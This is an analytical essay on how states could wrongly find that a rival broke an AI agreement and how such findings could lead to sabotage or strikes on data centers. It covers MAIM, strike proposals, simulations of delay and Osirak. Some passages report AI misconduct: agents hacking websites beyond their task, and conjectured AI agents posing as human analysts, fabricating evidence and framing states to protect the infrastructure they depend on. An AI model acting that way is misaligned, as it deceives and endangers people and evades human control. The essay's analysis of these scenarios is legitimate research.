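# The catastrophic costs of wrongly finding that a state has broken an AI agreement

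## What is a breach finding, and how can it be wrong?

States that compete in artificial intelligence may still want to forbid one another from activities such as secretly training an AI system beyond a given scale. Proposals for such agreements borrow from nuclear arms control and share its main difficulty, which is that someone has to judge, usually from partial evidence, whether the other side has complied. They can miss a violation, and a hidden project might then give one state a decisive lead or produce a system that nobody controls. They can also find a violation where there was none. The accuser might then attack data centers that were operating within the agreement, or both sides might abandon an agreement that was working.

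A *red line* is an AI activity or capability that states have agreed to forbid. A *breach finding* is a judgement, by a state or a joint body, that a party crossed a red line. A *false finding* is a breach finding against a party that had complied. A *missed breach* is a real breach that nobody finds or declares. The *threshold* is the probability of breach at which a state or joint body declares a breach or acts on one. Certainty is rarely available, so everyone who judges a breach applies some threshold, even if they have never written it down. Lowering the threshold without better evidence means fewer missed breaches but more false findings, and only better evidence can reduce both.

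### The reference agreement

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China promise to declare every training run above a set amount of compute in advance and to allow monitoring of it. A training run is the long computation in which an AI model learns from data, and compute is the chips and processing power used to train and run AI. Large training runs remain legal, but a party crosses the red line if it fails to declare a run above the set amount or does not let others monitor it.

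National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and request managed access (a visit on terms that protect the host's secrets) when the evidence pointed to non-compliance. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley presents this as an agreement to give each side warning, which is weaker than a cap on capability, and says it suits rivals who both expect to go on developing AI and both fear surprise. A state that expected a short lead to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to sign.

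No such agreement was in force in late November 2026. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is drafted as a binding treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported in September that it had not yet taken effect. The Council of Europe counts 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. Once the convention is in force, a conference of the parties would interpret the text and follow its implementation, but Portfolio notes that the conference would not be a court and could not impose sanctions.

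Washington and Beijing have put even less in writing. Their September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*, although the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found this apparent red line in no written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asks in general terms that AI remain under human control. President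 Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) could report neither their content nor a date. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

If either government accused the other of letting a machine decide on a strike, they would have no agreed text to check the accusation against and no joint body to hear it, so the accuser's own intelligence service would judge whether it was true.

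### Who makes the finding

Whether a joint body or a national intelligence service makes the finding affects how errors arise and how they can be corrected. Under the reference agreement, the secretariat works from records that both governments have agreed to supply, and the accused state can answer a suspicion by opening a building for inspection. An intelligence service may have better evidence, perhaps an intercepted message or a source inside a laboratory. But it often cannot show that evidence without losing the source, so the accused gets no chance to explain it, and the service reports to a government that may already fear a breach. An agency might also report a breach while the secretariat is still waiting for access, and the agency's government would then have to choose which to believe.

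A joint body also has weaknesses. Members from the two sides could deadlock, which would tend to lead to missed breaches, and the secretariat might well depend on tips from the same national agencies. It also cannot demand unlimited access. Daley, drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, points out that inspections that reassure one side can expose the other's vulnerabilities, so every effort to protect secrets leaves some doubt.

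During the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and on-site inspections gave assurance but also opportunities for espionage. Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty that the parties signed later that year did not cover underground tests. A threshold for finding an AI breach would also be a political judgement. Engineers can estimate the probability of a breach, but they have no special standing to decide what probability is high enough to justify a finding.

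### Four sources of error

**Ambiguous activity.** Some conduct fits both a breach and an innocent explanation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) discusses the proposal that rivals deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. In its example, the United States sees China hoarding high-end chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The commentary assumes that the rivals spy on each other and have no agreement, but the example also applies under one. Under the reference agreement, a warehouse full of chips breaks no rule, and it generates no usage records because the chips are not running yet. An analyst who sees the purchases but no matching declaration can do little more than guess at the buyer's intentions.

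The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, an earlier arms control agreement, banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Someone who saw only the first stage could not have known which missile it belonged to.

The rule can be ambiguous too. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major military actions and how much human participation their understanding requires. The reference agreement would need similar decisions. For example, a laboratory might train a model, stop for a month and then resume, and the total might exceed the set amount only if this counts as one run. Two honest governments could then agree on every fact and still disagree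 about whether there was a breach.

In a case of **wrong attribution**, something improper did happen, but the finding is mistaken about who was behind it. In 2026, The Straits Times reports, the American laboratory OpenAI acknowledged that its autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks online by themselves) had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The news broke during Xi's September visit to Washington. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert wrote that the incident raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts with no political decision behind them. The researcher Christopher LaRoche thought it was unclear how the American and Chinese governments would assure each other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents entered either country's sensitive infrastructure in the same way.

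The case is good evidence that intrusions happen without a state's order. It does little to show that a rival government would misread one, because Australia is an American ally and the company admitted what its agents had done. Suppose a stray agent got into a Chinese computing cluster and altered its usage records. The secretariat would find records that did not match the chip inventory, which is also what it would expect if China were hiding a training run.

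Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, thinks attribution could become even harder with "self-sovereign" AI, meaning systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. He argues that a frightened government that detected such a system during a crisis, but could not be sure who was behind it, might have reason to believe that its adversary controlled it.

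Attribution can also be partly right. If a Chinese company conducted an undeclared run without its government's knowledge, it would be correct to find that the run took place but wrong to find that Beijing ordered it. Whether Beijing had complied would depend on how far the agreement holds governments responsible for their companies, which the drafters should settle in advance.

**Faulty analysis.** Analysts sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from genuine evidence that points to the right country. AI Frontiers argues that chips, compute and data centers are unreliable proxies for AI progress, because new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from data also drive it. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which senior US policymakers said surprised them. Its developers spent considerably less than American laboratories did on comparable frontier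 models, and attributed the savings partly to advances in algorithmic design.

That episode was an underestimate, and no agreement was in place, but the same mistaken assumption could lead to a false finding. An analyst might believe that a given level of performance requires a given amount of compute, then find a Chinese model that performs far better than its declared training run should allow. The developer could have hidden a training run or found a better algorithm. If past experience leads the analyst to discount the second explanation, a developer with a better algorithm will appear to have broken the agreement.

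**Deliberate deception by a third party.** Panda starts from an old problem in nuclear strategy, *catalytic* nuclear war, in which a third party deliberately sets off a war between two nuclear-armed states. The term also covers a third party deliberately making an existing crisis worse. The third party acts because it stands to gain. In most of the literature it is a smaller nuclear power or an ally of one of the two states, and in some newer work it is a terrorist organization. Panda adds the possibility that it is an AI agent or a group of them.

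Several of his scenarios could be adapted to manufacture a breach finding. In one, an AI system poses online as a human analyst of a country's missile programs and builds such a strong record that journalists cite it and a rival's intelligence agencies quietly follow it. During a crisis, it publishes fabricated but consistent evidence that the country has moved warheads forward, and the rival's analysts give the claim great weight because the source has never been wrong. An AI system could fabricate evidence of an undeclared training run in much the same way. In another scenario, two nuclear-armed states are competing to regulate frontier AI, and their efforts begin to threaten computing infrastructure that an AI agent depends on. A crisis between the two states might then be useful to the agent, which could carry out a cyberattack on one and plant the blame on the other.

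These are conjectures. Panda asks readers in his subtitle to humor him, and he concedes that the false-analyst scenario assumes the target state is not using similarly competent AI agents of its own. The motive to deceive does not depend on AI, though. A state outside the agreement, or a company that wanted to train without limits, could also benefit from seeing it collapse. Unlike earthquakes and other sources of error, deceivers can choose their moment, so a forger could wait for a diplomatic crisis.

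AI Frontiers expects that states might put out false information to understate their AI progress. This would directly cause missed breaches, but a government caught lying once will also have trouble persuading others when it later tells the truth.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitoring system that nobody deceives, and that performs well by ordinary standards, can produce mostly false alarms if breaches are rare. The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real system. Suppose that 1% of suspected sites are in breach, that monitoring sets off an alarm at 90% of the sites in breach, and that the *false-alarm rate*, the chance that a compliant party sets off an alarm in a given period, is 5% for each site. For 10,000 suspected sites the expected results are these:

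| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90 are correct, so the probability of a breach given an alarm is about 15%. There are so many compliant sites that a small error rate among them produces more alarms than a high detection rate among the few offenders. A secretariat with a threshold of 10% would declare a breach after every alarm and be wrong about 85% of the time. With a threshold of 50%, it would need more evidence before declaring a breach.

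The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If other information had already narrowed the list so that 20% of the sites on it were in breach, the same alarm would be right about 82% of the time. The true share for an AI agreement is unknown because no such agreement has a record of compliance, and a government that distrusts its rival will tend to assume a high one.

A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first test's. Alarms from two such tests, each with the rates above, raise the probability of breach from 1% to about 77%. But the errors often share a cause. If a satellite analyst and a procurement analyst both start out believing that the chips are for a secret training run, or both rely on the same planted document, their agreement adds much less evidence, and possibly none.

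## How could a wrong finding lead to sabotage or strikes on data centers?

Most of the damage from a false finding comes from how the accuser responds. It might only protest or ask for another inspection. But several writers have published proposals in which a state might use force against a rival's AI projects. They explain at length why a state might have to act quickly, but say much less about how sure it should be before it does.

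### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best known of these proposals is *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), the deterrence by threat of sabotage that AI Frontiers examines. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in March 2025 in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Their argument starts from *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of such a system might gain weapons and an economy that no other country could match. If the state lost control of it, everybody would be in danger. A rival loses either way, so it has a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. As AI Frontiers reconstructs the reasoning, the major powers understand this, so they watch each other's AI work and will act if they see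 a rival getting close. In national security, a threat can count as existential if it would end a country's power but leave its people alive, so the danger need not be extinction.

The possible responses escalate in steps. Espionage comes first, because a state has to know about a project before it can interfere with it. Covert sabotage comes next, followed by cyberattacks that the victim is bound to notice, then strikes (physical military attacks) on data centers, and in the worst case hostilities that spread beyond AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think strikes would probably be unnecessary, since quieter methods could do enough harm to a project. They hope that nobody will bid for dominance if everybody understands how the responses could escalate.

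The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. The two differ in how sure a state can be before it acts, which matters a great deal for false findings. A nuclear power whose forces could survive a first attack could wait until warheads had landed before it retaliated, and by then it would know that the attack was real. MAIM relies on *preventive* sabotage, which is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger later. (A *pre-emptive* attack is meant to forestall an attack that seems imminent.) If superintelligence gave its owner unbeatable power, a rival that waited for proof would act too late, so anyone who carries out a MAIM threat is acting on a forecast about an unfinished project.

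Hendrycks and his co-authors say the trigger is an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". They worry most about intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and so help build their successors faster. They do not say how probable such a bid must be before a rival acts. They recognize that a rival could misread what it sees, and want states to learn to tell destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. AI Frontiers doubts that Washington or Beijing would make this distinction accurately and in time.

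Monitoring would be difficult partly because at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites. The proposers suggest that AI-assisted verification could help once development becomes less centralized, but the tools do not exist yet. AI Frontiers describes security at Western laboratories as shockingly lax, whereas Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. If so, American officials would have to infer a project's purpose from its chips and buildings more often than Chinese officials would, and that kind of evidence is the most open to an innocent explanation.

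### How a breach finding could set off MAIM

MAIM needs no agreement and is not a way of enforcing one, so a state could suffer sabotage under it without having broken any promise. A breach also need not involve a bid for dominance. Under the reference agreement, a country would be in breach if one of its laboratories failed to declare a training run slightly above the set amount, even if the model forecast the weather and the failure was a clerical error. A fully declared and monitored run might frighten a rival far more than that.

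Officials could easily move from one judgement to the other, though. Suppose an intelligence service reports that China has carried out an undeclared run. Because the run was undeclared, nobody outside China knows how large it was or what it was for. Officials in Washington ask why Beijing would hide an ordinary project, and the most worrying answer is that Beijing expected others to try to stop this one. The finding also lets them publicly justify sabotage as a response to a violation, when previously it would have been an unprovoked attack. If the government has already prepared sabotage plans with MAIM in mind, it only has to decide to use them.

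This reasoning can fail in two ways, because the run may not have happened, or it may have been nothing like a bid for dominance. In the illustration in the previous section, monitoring set off 585 alarms, of which 90 were correct. Suppose that one breach in five is a bid for dominance, and that monitoring detects all kinds of breach equally well. Only 18 of the 585 alarms, about 3%, would then be caused by a bid. A government that sabotaged every site with an alarm would attack 495 compliant sites and 72 with lesser breaches to hit those 18. Two independent tests raised the probability of a breach to about 77%, but the probability of a bid for dominance would still be only about 15%. The share of one in five is a guess, like the other numbers, but unless every breach is a bid for dominance, a finding is more likely to be right about a breach than to have uncovered the kind of breach MAIM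 is supposed to deter.

An agreement might still make mistaken sabotage less likely. A government that saw a rival hoarding chips could compare the purchases with the rival's declarations and ask for a visit, instead of relying only on spying. But an agreement could also make a hidden data center look more suspicious. Rivals expect some secrecy when there is no agreement, but once a state has promised openness, a data center missing from the records looks like evidence of guilt, even though someone may have left it out by mistake.

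### What evidence other proposals require

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes considers American intervention. Stokes works at CNAS and was a national security official under President Obama. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is used here to mean AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes assumes, without predicting it, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how the United States and China would compete.

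Stokes's recommendations are milder than the headlines about them. He wants Washington to run a scenario exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene" against Chinese development of AGI, set up a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, and open diplomatic channels to China on AI. The passages on force reached the public mostly through the press. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on a "laggard state" that could try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. That wording would apply equally well to China if the United States were ahead. In TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes calls attacks with missiles and bombs the final option and the one with the most risk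 of escalation.

None of this sets a standard of evidence. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which relays the South China Morning Post, reports that Stokes wants Washington to begin assessing what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. Doing this before a crisis is sensible, but it may not produce a clear answer. Stokes acknowledges that AGI might emerge in a way that is "neither discrete nor observable", which would leave analysts with no single event to look for.

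Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, called in TIME magazine in March 2023 for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, backed by force if necessary. He wrote that if intelligence indicates that a country outside the agreement is building a cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, governments should be less afraid of a shooting conflict than of a violation of the moratorium, and should be willing to "destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". He does not say how reliable the intelligence must be, and the country need not have started training anything. A country outside the agreement has made no promise to break, so a strike on it would not, strictly speaking, follow a false finding that it had broken the agreement. But the error would be the same if the building turned out to house an ordinary cloud service.

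Yudkowsky accepts this risk because he expects that superintelligence would leave no survivors. He would have nuclear-armed allies run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. The more likely someone thinks that outcome is, the more mistaken strikes they will tolerate to avoid it.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence. The draft comes closest to a legal standard. A party may take "protective actions", which include sabotage and military attack, if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is pursuing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party must first try other measures, such as sanctions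 or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Under the draft, parties should also not treat protective actions as a provocation or retaliate against them.

These conditions would exclude some mistakes. A state could hardly defend bombing a data center over a missing declaration that it had never asked about. But "credible" does not specify how likely a violation must be. Most of the alarms in the earlier illustration were false, even though they came from a system that sounds credible enough. The exception for emergencies weakens the safeguard further, because a state that wrongly believes a rival is about to complete a superintelligence will also believe that it faces an emergency. It would then skip the slower steps, which are the most likely to reveal the error.

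The request not to retaliate seems hardest to rely on. A government that had broken the agreement might recognize that it was caught and give way, but one that had complied would know the attack had no basis, and its public would be asking how it planned to respond. A state that never joined the agreement would not have accepted any obligation to hold back.

### From a misread purchase to a retaliatory attack

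In AI Frontiers' example, Washington sees China buying chips for a cloud computing project and mistakes the project for a surge in AI. Officials then activate their sabotage plans, China retaliates, and the two countries escalate. AI Frontiers describes these steps only briefly.

Before a state moves from suspicion to sabotage, someone can normally ask for a second source or suggest calling Beijing. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that sabotage plans would activate automatically, which would remove that chance. Rapid AI progress could have almost the same effect without automation, because officials who believed that a breakthrough could become an overwhelming lead within days would see little use in an inspection that took weeks to arrange.

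AI Frontiers describes two options they would then have. They could wait for clearer information, or they could attack, judging that retaliation and escalation might do less harm than living under a rival's permanent dominance. This comparison favors attack too easily because it treats the breakthrough as certain. An attack would bring retaliation whether or not the suspicion was correct, but dominance is a danger only if it was. Officials who thought a breakthrough was 15% likely would have to give the harm of dominance only 15% of its full weight.

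China knows that it was building a cloud service and that the American accusation is false, but it doesn't know whether the Americans believe the accusation. A government that wanted to cripple a competitor and clear the way for its own superintelligence project might make the same accusation and carry out the same sabotage. China could therefore mistake an American error for a bid for dominance, which under MAIM would justify sabotage in return. It would also have good reason to secretly move its remaining chips somewhere safer, which American analysts would probably take as confirmation that it had something to hide.

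### The spiral of mutual pre-emption

Either side could attack before any sabotage has happened. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each government expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, and so concludes that it had better attack first. Each knows that the other can reason this way, which gives both another reason to hurry.

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will attack first. It would lose *L* if that happened, and *F* if it attacked first itself, including losses from retaliation. Suppose also that it loses nothing by waiting if no attack comes. Its expected loss from waiting is then *qL*, so attacking first looks better when *qL* is greater than *F*, which means *q* is greater than *F/L*. If *L* is 100 and *F* is 40, the government prefers to attack once it thinks the probability of a rival attack is above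 40%.

A false finding can raise *q*. Suppose Beijing puts the chance of an American attack at 10%, so it waits. Washington then announces that China has conducted a secret training run and that it reserves the right to respond. Beijing's estimate rises to 50%, and it now prefers to attack, even though it knows it has complied. Washington may have meant only to impose sanctions, but American officials can do the same calculation from China's side, see that China has a reason to attack, and raise their own estimate of the danger. A state's compliance does not protect it from this reasoning, because the reasoning depends on what its accuser seems to believe.

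The calculation also shows that the spiral argument is weaker for data centers than for nuclear missiles. In a nuclear crisis, a state is tempted to strike first because it hopes to destroy the enemy's missiles on the ground before the enemy can launch them. Bombing a data center destroys no missiles and leaves the victim's cyber units largely intact, so the victim can still retaliate in full. The attacker's loss *F* is then nearly as large as *L*. If *F* is 90 instead of 40, the government should wait unless it puts the chance of a rival attack above 90%. If a state wants to destroy its rival's data centers because it expects to lose its own, it could usually do so just as well after being attacked.

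The spiral is therefore less plausible for strikes than it first appears, but it could still arise in two situations. First, a state may have covert access to a rival's computer systems. The rival might discover and close that access at any time, so a state that expects a confrontation may feel that it has to use the access or lose it. Second, AI systems might come to carry out a large part of a country's cyber or military operations. Disabling the data centers that ran them would then weaken an attack, which would make those data centers much more comparable to missiles on the ground.

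Each side's estimate of *q* also depends on what it thinks the other is planning in peacetime, and the reception of Stokes's work shows how easily plans can sound worse abroad. Stokes recommended an exercise, but *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, accused CNAS of openly discussing a pre-emptive strike. It warned that the think tank's ideas could become official policy, since many people connected with it had advised or joined American governments, and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. The newspaper has its own reasons to dramatize American hostility, so the editorial is poor evidence of what Chinese military planners believe. But Chinese officials who took it even half seriously would already have a higher estimate of the danger before anyone accused them of anything.

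### Would anyone carry out the threat?

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that MAIM's threat is not credible, and that there is no clear point at which a rival would carry it out. To carry it out, an American president would have to risk war with a nuclear-armed country that had attacked nobody, in order to stop an unfinished computer program whose power was still in dispute. Chinese leaders might reasonably doubt that any president would give that order, and if they doubt it, the threat will not deter them much.

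The second part of the objection is that MAIM sets no clear line. A missile launch happens at a definite time and place, but AI improves by degrees. A developer cannot tell how much further it may go before a rival attacks, and the rival can always tell itself that the next small improvement will not be decisive. An agreement could therefore seem attractive to supporters of MAIM, because a red line supplies the clear point that the original proposal lacks and a breach finding signals that a state has passed it.

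A public warning that a government will respond to any breach would make a false finding more dangerous. Once the government has declared a breach, it cannot easily do nothing, because its rivals would take its next warning less seriously. If it later came to doubt the evidence, it would have to admit that its experts were wrong or respond anyway. Had it been vague about what would trigger a response, officials could drop a weak suspicion without anyone noticing.

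The forecaster Peter Wildeford, who also compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence, doubted that mutual sabotage would work. States can see much less of a rival's AI progress than of a missile attack, and they cannot count on sabotage to stop a determined project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, where they reasonably ask readers to compare deterrence with the alternatives. A threat does not have to be certain to deter, and a laboratory's backers might hesitate to spend billions on a project with even a modest chance of being sabotaged. A developer that does not know exactly what would provoke sabotage may also stay well short of it.

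This defense is stronger when the target is guilty than when it is innocent. Deterrence depends on a state being able to avoid attack by holding back. Suppose sabotage follows every alarm from the monitoring system described earlier, which flags 90% of breaches and 5% of compliant sites. Complying then lowers a developer's chance of sabotage by 85 percentage points, which is a strong reason to comply. If suspicion during a crisis raised the false-alarm rate to 40% and detection stayed the same, the reduction would be only 50 points. The more often a state attacks by mistake, the less its rivals gain from restraint, so supporters of MAIM have as much reason as anyone to want high standards of evidence.

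The demand for quick action also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI first wins everything, which many analysts reject. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as a cause of the danger. It proposes deterring AI-fueled conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attacker would have less to gain. If a rival's lead would be gradual and recoverable, a government can wait for better evidence after an alarm. But leaders act on what they believe about AI, and an official who expected permanent defeat would not wait just because scholars thought that fear was exaggerated.

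Threats to strike a nuclear-armed country are hard to believe, but threats of sabotage are much more credible. Wilkins quotes Stokes as suggesting that cyberattacks against AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Covert sabotage therefore seems a more likely response to a false finding than a strike. Officials may also approve sabotage on evidence they would not accept for a bombing, because it seems less risky. Since sabotage is secret, the accused state may not learn that it is suspected until the damage is done, too late to offer an inspection that would clear it.

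Covert sabotage after a false finding could also lead to a strike later, because the state would not see the slowdown it could hope for if the project were real. The chips that aroused suspicion would still be there, the cloud service would still be drawing power, and there would be no sign that the secret training run had stopped, because it never existed. An analyst who remained sure of the original finding would conclude that the sabotage had failed, and might advise the government to try something stronger.

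## What would a mistaken strike achieve, and what could follow?

Bombing a data center destroys the chips inside it, but the country that owned them can usually buy or make more. The attacker mainly gains delay, and risks retaliation to get it. If the accused state had complied, there was no forbidden project to delay, so the attacker takes the same risk for almost no benefit.

### How much delay an accurate strike could buy

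A simulation published in 2026 estimated this delay for the United States and China. Its author chose as the target a level of AI capability that an attacker might want to prevent, and expressed it as the *effective compute* needed to train such a system. Effective compute depends on software as well as chips. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The author took an existing forecast of growth in the world's compute, estimated each country's share, and added a model of software progress in which researchers improve algorithms faster when they have more compute for experiments. The simulation removes some of one country's compute on a chosen date and measures how much later that country reaches the target.

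The scenarios differ in the share of compute destroyed, whether the attack also cuts the supply of new chips, whether it happens once or continues, and whether the victim's government pools the surviving compute. In the mildest scenarios, the attacker hits either existing compute or the supply of new chips. In the middle ones it hits both, and in the most severe it also keeps destroying new capacity as the victim brings it online.

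Overall, the attacks delayed the victim by roughly one to five years. Destroying only existing compute caused little delay, even when the victim lost 90% of it, because on current trends the victim adds more compute each year than the last and soon replaces what it lost. Cutting the supply of new chips caused a much longer delay, but only if it happened before the victim had installed most of the chips it needed. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of no more than three years in any scenario.

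Early attacks cause the most delay, but they come before anyone has seen the powerful models that might justify them. Waiting for better evidence reduces the delay an attack can cause, so a government that cares most about delay will be drawn to attack when false findings are most likely.

The author conservatively estimates that a delay of several years would require hitting several dozen targets, but a breach finding will often concern only one or a few sites. Destroying only the suspected site would barely slow a large country's AI development, and a campaign big enough to slow it would have to include many sites that nobody had accused of a breach. Since the reference agreement permits declared training runs, even an accurate finding could lead states to bomb mostly lawful data centers.

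The victim can also recover much of the loss by reorganizing. In the simulation, its government can give nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for research instead of serving customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 units of compute, its leading company uses 30 of them, and an attack destroys half the total. If the company then receives nine-tenths of the remaining 50 units, it has 45, which is 50% more than before the attack. In the simulation, this reallocation nearly cancelled the effect of one large attack, and some of the more limited attacks left the leading project with more compute than it would otherwise have had.

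Several assumptions in the simulation may understate the delay. The victim keeps to its original building schedule whatever the cost, although investors might hesitate to fund new data centers after seeing others bombed. The attack destroys only compute, so the victim keeps its researchers. Software also improves very quickly as AI systems take over more of the research, and without that acceleration, the lost chips would matter for longer. On the other hand, the simulation assumes that the attacker can destroy the chosen share of compute, which would be extremely difficult against a nuclear-armed country. The figures for China also rest on sparse data. The simulation uses an estimate that China has about 14% of world compute and assumes that this share will fall to 9% by the time of the attack.

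The range of one to five years is therefore rough. The broader conclusion that strikes delay AI but do not stop it is more secure, because other writers reach it with a different argument. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reasons that developers will eventually be able to pass today's frontier without big data centers, as algorithms and hardware improve and they learn to spread training across many places. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says a key assumption of MAIM is that a successful attack forestalls smarter-than-human AI, and doubts that MAIM as proposed would deter effectively.

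### When the accused state had complied

All these delays are relative to the timeline of a country racing toward superintelligence. If a state had complied with an agreement not to race, a strike would not delay its forbidden system, because none was under way. The strike would still give a suspicious rival some benefit by destroying chips that the state might have used for a later breach, but the rival would have attacked a state that was keeping its promise.

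In the illustrative monitoring system described earlier, the chance that the site housed a bid for dominance was about 3% after one alarm. If a strike delays a real bid by three years and otherwise delays nothing, the average delay per strike is about one month. Alarms from two independent tests raise the chance to about 15% and the average delay to between five and six months. The attacker would risk retaliation every time, including in the great majority of cases where the strike delayed nothing.

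A mistaken strike could also make a breach more likely. Officials would see that declaring the state's large training runs and letting others monitor them had not protected it, and they might suspect that the records they supplied had helped the attacker. Besides hiding the surviving chips, they would have good reasons to stop sharing records and put the leading project under military control. They might also decide that they needed more powerful AI to deter another attack. Even if the state took each step for defense, the result would be the secret, centralized program that the accuser wrongly believed it was attacking.

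Some of this might happen without a strike. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to concentrate its compute in very large clusters so that at least one Chinese laboratory can come close to American ones. It also expects China to conceal its strengths and weaknesses. If so, an analyst who found a hidden Chinese cluster after a strike could not assume that the strike had caused it.

Instead of defying the attacker, a government might decide that large AI projects had become too dangerous to continue, or accept much closer inspection in return for safety. Nobody has bombed a state over an AI agreement, so the nearest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs.

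### What happened after Israel bombed Osirak

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-supplied research reactor at Osirak in Iraq before it began operating. Iraq belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and had accepted international inspections. *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) treats the Osirak strike as a warning about the risks of miscalculation.

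Israel seems to have been right that Iraq wanted a bomb but mostly wrong about the reactor. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), recounts that Saddam Hussein publicly called the reactor purchase the first actual step toward an Arab atomic weapon in 1975, and in 1979 told his scientists to build a bomb in defiance of the treaty. But the reactor was poorly suited to making one. Israel estimated that it could produce four times as much plutonium a year as Iraq estimated, and about eight times as much as the CIA did. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and Reiter thinks that they or the inspectors would have noticed any diversion of plutonium, and that France would then have cut off the fuel. Because Saddam did want a bomb, the case is an imperfect match for a false finding against a state that had complied.

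After the attack, Reiter writes, Saddam brought back a leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been under arrest since 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The nuclear program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, and became entirely secret. Iraq stayed in the NPT on Jafar's advice. He argued, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could keep confirming that the old reactor was in ruins while the new program grew elsewhere.

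In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer uses new Iraqi sources to conclude that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, yet Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later, when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the program.

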